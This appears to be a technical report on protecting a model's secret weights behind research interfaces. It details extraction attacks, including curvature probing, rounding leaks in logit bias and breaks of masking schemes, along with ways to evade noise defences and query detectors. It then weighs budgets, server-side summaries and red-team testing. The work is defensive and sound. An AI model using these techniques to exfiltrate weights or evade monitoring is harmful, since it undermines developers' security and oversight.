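Storing a model's weights in fewer bits, which is sometimes suggested as a form of noise, did not hide the hidden dimension of Llama-7B. Carlini and colleagues found the same value with the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits. This makes sense, because lower precision doesn't change the number of columns in the final projection, and the logit vectors still lie in a subspace with at most that many dimensions.

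Rounding the replies is a different measure, and it does most damage to attacks that subtract nearly equal numbers. The curvature attacks on feed-forward blocks are the clearest case. To measure how two input coordinates interact, the user moves each of them up or down by a small step ε and combines the four outputs:

$$\frac{f_{++}-f_{+-}-f_{-+}+f_{--}}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

The signs show which way each coordinate moved. If each output has independent noise of size σ, the four errors combine to about 2σ, and the division turns this into

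$$\frac{\sigma}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The calculation multiplies noise by about 55,600 with a step of 0.003, which Shi and Fu used in their high-precision tests, but by only 50 with a step of 0.1. Noise of 0.0001, far too small for a researcher to notice, would cause an error of 5.6 with the smaller step and 0.005 with the larger one.

An attacker can therefore escape much of the noise by taking larger steps. Making the step ten times as long reduces the noise as much as 10,000 repeats would, and takes no extra queries. The drawback is that the curvature itself changes over a longer step, which adds an error proportional to ε². For some constants *a* and *b*, the total error is roughly

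$$a\varepsilon^2+\frac{b\sigma}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The error is smallest when the step makes the two terms equal, and it is then 2√(*ab*σ). This minimum grows only with the square root of the noise, so a developer would have to add a hundred times as much noise to make the attacker's best measurement ten times worse.

Hasan and Vassilev tested these defences on one of their small vision transformers by rounding the block's outputs to four decimal places or adding random noise of size 0.0001. The table gives the average match between recovered and true weight directions, where 1 is perfect. Without either defence, the average was 0.92.

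| Step | Outputs rounded to four decimals | Random noise of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

At the attack's usual step of 0.01, noise and rounding both seemed to work completely, and no recovered direction scored above 0.90. At a step of 0.30, about 87 percent of recovered directions scored above 0.90 in both tests. Rounding to four decimals causes a typical error of only 0.00003, which probably explains why rounding failed at smaller steps than noise did.

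The attacker can find a good step without knowing the true weights by choosing the one whose recovered directions best fit the measurements. Each step tried takes another 8,193 queries, so trying all five in the table takes about 41,000. Hasan and Vassilev show that testing noise and rounding against one fixed step can greatly overstate the protection they give. They don't rule out these defences, and stronger versions might work.

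Shi and Fu tested coarser rounding on a gated block from Qwen3-0.6B. The server calculated in 64 bits and rounded only the vector it returned.

| Format of the reply | Step | Candidate units found, of 3,072 | Median error of the rebuilt block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.3 | 3,071 | 0.8% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 and 10 | 3,072 | 1.9% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5 | 2,975 | 8.0% |

Bfloat16, which is the same size as FP16 but keeps fewer significant digits, gave the best protection. Shi and Fu found that number of units only after relaxing the attack's standard for accepting a candidate. But the 8 percent error came when the attacker used 128 of the block's outputs. In the earlier run, with the whole block in bfloat16, the attacker used 512 outputs and the error was 4.6 percent. Extra outputs may partly make up for lost digits, though the two runs also differed in other ways.

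Most researchers would lose little from 16-bit replies, since models commonly run at that precision anyway. These replies are a worthwhile defence against curvature attacks, but they protect much less against a user who reads the input and output of a single matrix, because calculating the matrix from those readings doesn't magnify rounding errors when the inputs vary in every direction.

How the server rounds also matters if users can write activations. Suppose a weight is 2.34 and the server rounds outputs to whole numbers. An input of 1 returns 2, but an input of 100 returns 234, which reveals the weight exactly. Keeping a fixed number of significant digits prevents this, because the rounding becomes coarser as the output grows. Limiting the size of uploaded vectors would also help, but it would rule out some steering experiments.

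### Rounding that gives information away

Rounding can also create a leak, as in Chen and Gong's attack on logit biases. They found that the server can prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before it adds the user's biases.

In the earlier three-digit example, the user had to distinguish logits of 9 and 8 from logits of 8.5 and 7.5. After the subtraction, both pairs become 0 and −1. Biases of 1 and 2.04 then give 1 and 1.04 in both cases, so the server picks the same token.

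Chen and Gong compared 38,968 pairs of replies to the same query, where the logits in each pair differed only by a common offset. The original program picked different tokens in 2,578 pairs. When the program did the subtraction before adding the biases, it picked the same token in every pair. Doing the subtraction after adding the biases left all 2,578 differences in place, because the rounding had already happened.

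The fix has almost no effect on users. It changed none of the token choices in 9,216 tests with random biases. In 3,168 tests designed to put two tokens almost level, it changed 369 choices, all of them ties that the original rounding had created. Other settings need care. For example, a repetition penalty can depend on the offset, so moving the subtraction ahead of the penalty could change the text. The fix also leaves the differences between logits exposed, which is enough for the older attacks on the final projection.

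### Removing features

Removing a feature can stop an attack completely, but it also stops the research that uses the feature. Carlini and colleagues suggest dropping logit bias, which would end the attacks that depend on it. Researchers use logit bias to force a model's output into a fixed format and to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the model's scores.

A milder option is to let users supply a block-list of tokens that the model must not produce. Carlini and colleagues expect this to keep some of those uses while preventing their attack. That seems right if the interface returns only text, but not if it also returns log-probabilities calculated after the blocking. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the user blocks a token with a probability of 0.01. The top token's probability rises to 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and the user can calculate the blocked token's probability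 from the change. Blocking the most likely tokens would also reveal the log-probabilities of the next ones. To be safe, the interface would have to return either no log-probabilities or only those calculated before the blocking, for a fixed set of tokens.

Another proposal is to allow logit bias or log-probabilities, but never both in the same request. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when both are available. The rule makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it, as their token-only methods show. It is still a reasonable choice for a commercial service, where few customers need both, but it does not protect a research interface that returns full logits.

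Other settings can also reveal logits. Carlini and colleagues mention temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens appear more often, and a user can estimate their probabilities by counting them. A token with a probability of 1 percent would appear about 10,000 times in a million samples, enough to estimate its probability with a relative error of about 1 percent. This method is slow, but blocking it requires removing random sampling or restricting the temperature.

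The developer could change the model instead of the interface, so that its last matrix no longer turns a short vector into a much longer one. Carlini and colleagues describe a final layer that expands the vector to more numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, then applies a nonlinear function and computes the logits. For the example model, the last matrix alone would need more than 16 billion weights, almost a quarter as many as the whole model has now. Finlayson and colleagues considered several ways to hide the output space and found no obvious way to do it without either drastically changing the model or making the interface much less useful.

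### Limits on queries and returned data

To recover the hidden dimension, a user has to learn more logits for each prompt than the model has hidden dimensions. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt. At five logits per query, a limit of 1,638 queries would reveal at most 8,190 logits. The example model's hidden dimension is 8,192, so the redundancy that reveals it would never appear.

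The right query limit depends on the model's hidden dimension, so a limit calculated from it would reveal that dimension. The provider therefore has to set one limit for all its models, low enough for the model with the smallest hidden dimension. A limit based on vocabulary size would be far too high. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that, for a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, a user who has already mapped the output space can reconstruct a complete reply with about 800 calls instead of 20,000.

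The server would also need to remember every user's queries. Otherwise, someone could open several accounts, send the same prompt from each and combine the answers. A shared count for all users would prevent this, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it creates privacy risks. For example, someone who found a prompt's allowance already used up would learn that another user had sent it.

Limiting the number of requests is not enough, because one request can return a lot of data. When Carlini and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models, they used logit biases to make the model repeat one token many times, and they read four other logits at each step. Each repetition lengthened the text and so acted as a new prompt, which let them collect logits for many prompts with one request. A research interface could return far more data per request. A single request for the residual stream after every layer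 at 8,192 positions would return 5.4 billion numbers, or 10.7 gigabytes. With 100 such requests a day, a user could download more than a terabyte.

A budget should therefore count returned numbers as well as requests. If each reply is a single number, such a budget can guarantee that the weights won't be recovered exactly. Someone who received 10,000 16-bit results a day for a year would have 7.3 megabytes of data, about one part in 19,000 of the example model's weights. Even if only the 84-megabyte adapter from the earlier example were secret, a year of replies couldn't contain all of it. The guarantee doesn't cover copying of the model's abilities.

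For activations, a query limit low enough to guarantee that a weight matrix stays undetermined may be too low for useful research. If an interface returns the input and output of a matrix with 8,192 inputs, that guarantee requires all users together to receive fewer than 8,192 positions. Split among 20 research teams, that is 409 positions each, or about 300 words of text. Even this limit would reveal part of the matrix, because after 4,096 varied positions the users would know how it acts on half of the dimensions of its input space, and ordinary text might use those dimensions most.

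The limit also has to apply to each matrix separately, since with only a total in gigabytes, a user could use up the entire allowance on one layer. It can't restart every month, because users keep their old replies. It can restart when the weights change substantially, but not after a light fine-tune, which would leave most of the old information valid.

All these budgets depend on the developer knowing who is collecting the data. Distillers have used fraudulent accounts to get around identity checks, though these checks are easier to carry out for a few dozen research groups than for a public service. Even known users could pool their results, so the safest total budget is one that would be acceptable if all of them did.

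### Detecting an attack

A developer could look for suspicious query patterns instead of limiting every user. Curvature attacks send thousands of vectors that differ in only one or two coordinates, and the attack on gated blocks also sends pairs of exactly opposite vectors. Shi and Fu suggest that a service could detect these probes or limit their rate, but they didn't test either measure.

An attacker could make the pattern less obvious by stepping in random directions instead of along single coordinates, mixing the probes with ordinary requests, or dividing them among accounts. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier detectors for model theft were often vulnerable to attackers who adapted, and that a new one would have to improve on them. Honest research could also trigger such a detector, since a steering experiment may well add a vector in one run and subtract it in the next.

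Detection works least well against a user who can read activations on both sides of a matrix, which is also the access that leaks the most. To recover the matrix, this user needs only 8,192 positions of varied text and no unusual vectors, so the requests could come from any researcher running a dataset through the model. The developer can see which hook points a user has combined and how much data has left the server, but that amounts to enforcing a budget rather than recognising an attack.

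### Masked and shared computation

Cryptography offers stronger protection during a calculation. In secret sharing, each of two parties holds a random-looking part of a secret number. A weight of 7 could be split into 23 and −16. If both parties multiply their shares by an input of 2, they get 46 and −32, which add up to the right answer, 14, and neither party has seen the weight. To multiply two secret numbers or apply a nonlinear function, the parties must exchange further messages, which is why VeilTune generated terabytes of traffic to train a small language model.

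Masked exchange requires less computation. Suppose a trusted server uses an untrusted machine to multiply a secret activation of 5 by 3. The server adds a random mask of 12 and sends 17. The machine returns 51, and the server subtracts 36, which it calculated in advance as 3 × 12, to get 15. A real system uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that the masked number reveals nothing about the original. The server must use a new mask each time, because subtracting two messages with the same mask reveals the difference between the activations. Saini, Jiang and Liu used linear algebra to break systems that reused a few stored noise vectors to save time.

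Refael and colleagues' system, SLIP, uses fresh masks and aims to leave the trusted server with about a tenth of the computation or less. The trusted server and the untrusted machine both have to take part in every reply, which adds delay. They define security to mean that the untrusted machine learns no more from the exchange than it would by querying the complete model. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover what the replies reveal, such as activations returned to a researcher. Refael and colleagues point out that users can extract a model through its public interface however secure the computer is, because such attacks use the service as intended.

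Cheaper masks have a poor record even at protecting a model from the people who run the hardware. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke one called ArrowCloak. It is meant for a private model, fine-tuned from a public one, that runs on a customer's graphics processor with help from a small secure chip. Five earlier schemes had hidden the columns of each weight matrix by rescaling and shuffling them. Neither change affects a column's direction, so an attacker could match the columns to those of the public model. ArrowCloak also adds a different multiple of one secret vector **v** to each column **w**:

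$$\bar{\mathbf{w}}_i = p_i\,\mathbf{w}_i + q_i\,\mathbf{v}$$

Suppose the columns are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and **v** is (0, 0, 100). Adding 5**v** to the first and −7**v** to the second, with no rescaling, gives masked columns of (1, 2, 503) and (2, 1, −699). These point in very different directions from the originals, but only the third entry has changed. An attacker can identify that entry by its size, ignore it, and compare the remaining (1, 2) and (2, 1) with the public model.

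In a real matrix, **v** can point in any direction, but it dominates the masked columns, so the singular value decomposition finds it. The attack removes that direction, matches the remaining parts of the columns to the public model and then works out the scales, all without querying the private model. Across six tests, it matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns correctly, and the rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 percent of inputs.

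Using more mask vectors strengthened the defence. With 64 of them, the rebuilt version of one text classifier agreed with the original 95.5 percent of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48 percent, though the attack still matched 99.98 percent of the columns. But the secure chip has to store and correct for every extra vector, which uses up the savings that made the scheme attractive.

Liu and colleagues found that ArrowCloak's designers had argued in the wrong direction when they claimed that breaking the scheme was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. The designers had only rewritten their scheme so that it resembled the problem. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

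A research interface might apply a similar disguise by rotating every residual-stream vector with one secret matrix before returning it. Researchers could still train probes on the rotated vectors, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. But the rotation wouldn't stop an attacker, because solving for the weights in the rotated coordinates still gives a working model.

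## Choosing what a research interface may return and testing it

Noise, rounding and secret rotations all leave an attacker with something to solve for. A developer gains more by deciding which numbers leave the server in the first place. The attacks described so far suggest a review in eight steps:

1. List every output and every control. Outputs include training metrics, log files and error messages. Controls include temperature, logit bias and switching off parts of the model.
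2. Mark every combination of outputs that gives both sides of a linear map, and every control that lets a user choose the vector entering a block. Check all projects together, because users can send the same prompts to each of them.
3. Count the bits each reply can carry and compare the total with the size of the weights.
4. Replace raw vectors with results that the server computes, such as a probe's accuracy, an average or a few feature scores.
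5. Set a budget of returned data for each user and for all users together, over the whole life of the model.
6. Write down which test results would block the interface's release.
7. Attack an open-weight model of the same architecture through the same interface.
8. Repeat the review after any change to the model, the server software or the permitted experiments, and whenever someone publishes a better attack.

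The second step alone can decide a case. The developer should refuse or redesign any request that returns the vectors on both sides of a large matrix.

### Computing results on the server

NDIF, the research service for open-weight models, already works much as the fourth step requires. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how a researcher sends an experiment to the server as an intervention graph, a file that lists operations and connects them to named points in the model. Each connection carries a value either from the model into the researcher's operations or from those operations back into the model. The server runs the graph along with the model and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

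An older system, Petals, spreads a model over volunteers' machines. For activation patching, it sends the hidden states to the researcher, who changes them and sends them back. NDIF can do the patching itself and return only a measurement, such as the difference between two logits. In a direct comparison, NDIF was much faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted to avoid slow data transfers, but returning less data also reduces what leaks about the weights.

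The graph format would help a reviewer too. Garçon, Anthropic's internal research system, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, whereas with a graph the server could trace each saved value back to the activations it depends on before running anything. Researchers can also find many mistakes on their own machines, using stand-in arrays with the right shapes but no real values.

In its current form, NDIF would not keep a model's weights secret. Users can save the inputs, outputs and gradients of any module, and can write their own training loops. They work on a copy of the parameters, which prevents them from altering the shared model but doesn't hide the parameter values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage companies to do so. A company that did this would have to restrict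 what users can save.

Some summaries also reveal the individual values behind them. Suppose one entry of an activation averages 3.0 over ten texts and 3.2 over the same ten texts plus another. The entry for the extra text must be 11 × 3.2 − 10 × 3.0, or 5.2. An interface that returns averages over any set of texts therefore lets users calculate individual activations. Requiring large sets and rounding the averages makes the calculation less accurate, because multiplying by the number of texts magnifies the rounding error.

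A linear probe's feature score is a weighted sum of the entries in an activation, so the scores of 8,192 different probes on one text can contain all the information in an activation with 8,192 entries. A budget should therefore limit how many different probes a user can apply to the same text.

### How a researcher's code can export the weights

A summary protects the weights only if the server decides how to compute it. Suppose an interface reports only a probe's accuracy but lets researchers supply the code that trains and tests the probe. The code could look up a weight of 0.37 and classify exactly 37 of 100 test texts correctly, so that the reported accuracy of 37 percent reveals the weight. With 10,000 test texts, one accuracy figure can carry about 13 bits, enough for three weights stored at 4 bits each.

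A custom loss function creates the same problem, because a researcher can define a "loss" that equals any number inside the model. In a report on securing model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through an interface that runs arbitrary loss functions and returns the results. It gives the same warning about a function that reads one weight at a time, since a user can call it repeatedly.

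AI-written summaries need the same caution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to summarize or analyse information that a company can't share directly with its auditors. If the auditor writes the instructions and the AI can see raw weights, the instructions are another form of user-supplied code.

### RAND's three designs

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and set out five levels of security. The third level is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. At this level, even authorized staff use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND proposes three ways to build one.

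One design offers only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. RAND's examples include a text service that returns tokens or logits, although full logits reveal the final projection. For trusted researchers who fine-tune models, RAND suggests one function that takes embedding vectors and returns the final layer's results, and another that takes gradients at the final layer and returns gradients at the input. This resembles what a client gets in U-shaped split learning. Nobody has shown how to recover a large model's middle layers this way, but the researcher chooses the vectors that enter at both ends.

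Another design allows arbitrary code but caps the total output, for example at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. The third lets engineers work freely on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where no one may bring in or take out electronic devices. It relies on people being unable to memorize or write down many numbers. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research fits none of the three designs, because it gives full access to the weights.

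The yearly output cap for all users together has to override individual quotas, because those quotas can add up to a large share of a model's weights. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 GB of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, they could export 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief would be satisfied with 4-bit weights. If the terabyte held 16-bit weights, a 4-bit copy would take up 250 GB, which the 50 accounts could export in five months.

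The experts disagreed strongly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. The disruption depends partly on whether researchers need raw vectors or can use summaries.

### Three requests for the example model

Three requests to the example model of 70 billion weights show how large the difference can be. The table's sizes assume 16 bits per number and one bit per test mark.

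| Request | Raw design | Narrower design |
|---|---|---|
| Training a probe at layer 40 | 41 billion numbers (82 GB) | 1,001 numbers (2 KB) |
| Patching activations at all 80 layers | 46 billion numbers (92 GB) | 320,000 numbers (640 KB) |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | 4.2 billion numbers (8.4 GB) | 500 marks (63 bytes), or about 1 MB with written answers |

The weights are 140 GB. RAND recommends treating a model's useful size as at most a tenth of its file size, which gives 14 GB here. A cap of 1 percent a year would then allow 140 MB across all users. The three narrower designs together return about 1.7 MB, so researchers could run all three about 80 times a year. The raw version of the probe request alone would use almost 600 years of this budget.

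### Training a probe at one layer

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts of 500 tokens, each labelled true or false, and wants to know whether layer 40 represents the difference. If the interface returns raw activations, the researcher downloads the residual stream at all 5 million positions and trains a probe on their own computer.

The stream at a single layer doesn't include both the inputs and the outputs of any weight matrix, and nobody has published a way to recover a large model's weights from it. The danger comes from combining it with data from other projects. If another project returned layer 41's queries, keys and values for the same texts, a user could solve for three of that layer's weight matrices. If the secret model is a public one with a small adapter, the *VeilTune* experiment is more relevant, because the customer in that experiment copied an adapter from the hidden representations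 it produced.

In the narrower design, the researcher sends the labelled texts and the server trains the probe by a fixed method. The server returns the probe's accuracy on held-out texts and its scores on 1,000 of them. It can also store the probe under a name, so the researcher can use it in later experiments without seeing its weights.

The researcher can no longer notice unexpected patterns in the vectors or invent a new kind of probe. Negative results also become less convincing. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can tell a user's politics from a model's internal representations, this is stronger evidence against political flattery than any set of sample answers. But if the server offers only one kind of probe, that probe may fail only because another kind was needed.

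### Patching activations across all layers

Another researcher has 200 pairs of 20-token prompts and wants to find where the model stores the fact that differs between the two prompts in each pair. The experiment copies the residual stream from one prompt's run into the other's, at one layer and one position at a time. With 80 layers and 20 positions, that takes 1,600 runs per pair, or 320,000 in all.

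In the raw design, the researcher downloads the activations for all 400 prompts, uploads the vectors to insert, and receives full logits after each run. Roughly the first 8,200 runs could be enough to recover the final projection. If the researcher can also read a feed-forward block's output, they can use uploaded vectors to carry out the curvature attacks on that block.

Restricting uploads to small changes in natural activations might not prevent the attack that Hasan and Vassilev define. In that attack, the permitted inputs can be limited to those close to natural activations. The attacker needs small, exact steps around a starting point, which this rule would still allow.

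In the narrower design, the researcher names the prompts, layers and positions, and the server copies its own activations between runs. It returns the difference between the logits of two answers the researcher chose in advance. Recovering the final projection from these differences would take about 3,300 experiments of this size.

This design rules out steering with vectors from elsewhere, though the server could offer a few standard replacements, such as zero or an average over many texts. The researcher could also miss unexpected results, such as a patch that makes the model give a third answer while hardly changing the difference between the first two. Returning the most likely token after each run would reveal such cases and add only about 680 KB.

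### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities

Safety training can suppress a harmful ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety measures. An evaluator may therefore want to fine-tune a model to find out what it could do. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give a more reliable upper estimate of a model's abilities than prompting alone.

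The raw design returns a rank-16 adapter after each of 100 training steps. No published attack recovers a base model's weights from adapters alone, but the earliest adapters can contain projections of the weight gradients. Merged weights would give the evaluator the model itself, so the developer should refuse to return them.

In the narrower design, the tuned model stays on the server, and the interface returns a right or wrong mark for each of its answers to a 500-question test. The developer should supply its own training settings because, as Casper and colleagues point out, finding good ones can take weeks or months. With poor settings, a low score might show only that the training failed.

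The evaluator can't use a custom loss function, study which layers the training changed or give other researchers the adapter so they can check the result. Reading the answers would show whether the grading was fair. If the answers contain dangerous instructions, the evaluator can read them at the developer's offices instead of downloading them. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked training data and methods for bypassing safeguards could also help people misuse models.

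### Attacking a public model through the same interface

A developer can learn a good deal about how much an interface leaks by putting an open-weight model behind the same interface and asking a team to steal it. Calculation alone can't settle the question, particularly when the interface returns 16-bit activations from ordinary text. Llama-3 70B is a suitable test model because it has the same main widths as the example model. The team should see only what users will see, with the same rounding and the combined budget of all users. Someone else can then compare the team's results with the true weights.

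Researchers could also use the public model to develop experiments without using up the secret model's budget. Casper and colleagues describe a similar proposal for audits, in which auditors get complete access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real one.

The developer should measure the error in each recovered matrix, allowing for symmetries, and how well the model works when the recovered parts replace the originals. Both measures are necessary because a layer can work on ordinary text even if many of its weights are wrong. It also helps to train another copy from text alone, with the same effort, for comparison. If the copy made using the interface is no better, the interface adds little to the risk that any text service already carries.

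The attackers in the test must be free to change their methods. Noise substantially weakened Hasan and Vassilev's attack only until they adjusted the step size, so a test with a fixed attack script would have overstated the protection.

Before the test, the developer should specify which results would block the interface's release. This makes it harder for a company that wants to launch to explain away a bad result. The developer might decide to withhold the interface if the team, using ten times the total budget, recovers any matrix below the final projection well enough for the model to keep working, or if the team's copy is clearly better than the one trained on text. The tenfold margin allows for better attacks in future.

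A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more skilled team might have succeeded. RAND recommends automated and manual attempts to extract the weights, and continuing research on attacks against the interface, only from its fourth security level up. That level is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed hackers. For a research interface, these tests make sense at lower levels too, because its users will routinely send unusual requests.

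Small changes can invalidate an earlier test result. Chen and Gong's rounding leak, for example, depended on the order of two operations in the server software. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should come with stated assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A developer could apply the same rule to its approval of an interface.

Researchers, however, need a model that stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which scores changed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They recommend that providers let users select an exact version and keep old versions available. A fixed version also spares the developer some repeat reviews, but the total budget could then never restart.

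### How much access do outsiders need?

Casper and colleagues make the main case for going beyond text access. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, can't study a safety filter separately from the model behind it, and may have to rely on explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. With access to gradients, the auditor can search for failures much more efficiently. Examining the internal computation can also provide evidence that a failure won't occur, whereas sample outputs can show only that one does.

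Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. This is hard to achieve remotely because, if auditors can run their own code and receive the results, only a limit on the output prevents copying. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and call the design of such interfaces an open area of research. They also suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

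*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Anyone can query a model repeatedly, the method works for any architecture, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access for audits that need more scrutiny.

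Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach a model only through a "narrow API", with defences that detect or prevent theft of the weights. It cites the attack by Carlini and colleagues and calls for detection and rate limits if such threats prove plausible. That attack worked on OpenAI's models, so the threat to the final projection is already plausible. The threat to the rest of a large model is still unproven, but that is partly because closed models don't offer the access it would require.

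Much research on model internals doesn't need a secret model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models scoring below 40 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, even after much better open models became available. Some attacks developed on open models have also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A developer can reasonably ask whether the researcher could use an open-weight model instead. That usually won't work for an audit, which is meant to determine whether a particular model is safe.

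### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

At the start of 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, most evaluations should get at least 20 business days. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

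According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, so tests of the finished model come too late. Apollo has been preparing to serve as one of these evaluators.

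Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment. They therefore work on site with tools built for staff, not through a remote research interface. Their position is much like that of employees, so RAND's rules for insiders should apply to them too.

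On-site access moves part of the problem from what evaluators can see to what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can tell where the public evidence is incomplete, but they can't check what is missing.

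Charnock and colleagues warn that visiting evaluators could also unintentionally carry knowledge between companies. Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. On-site access is practical only for a few people, so a university group that wants to study a closed model's activations would still need a remote interface.
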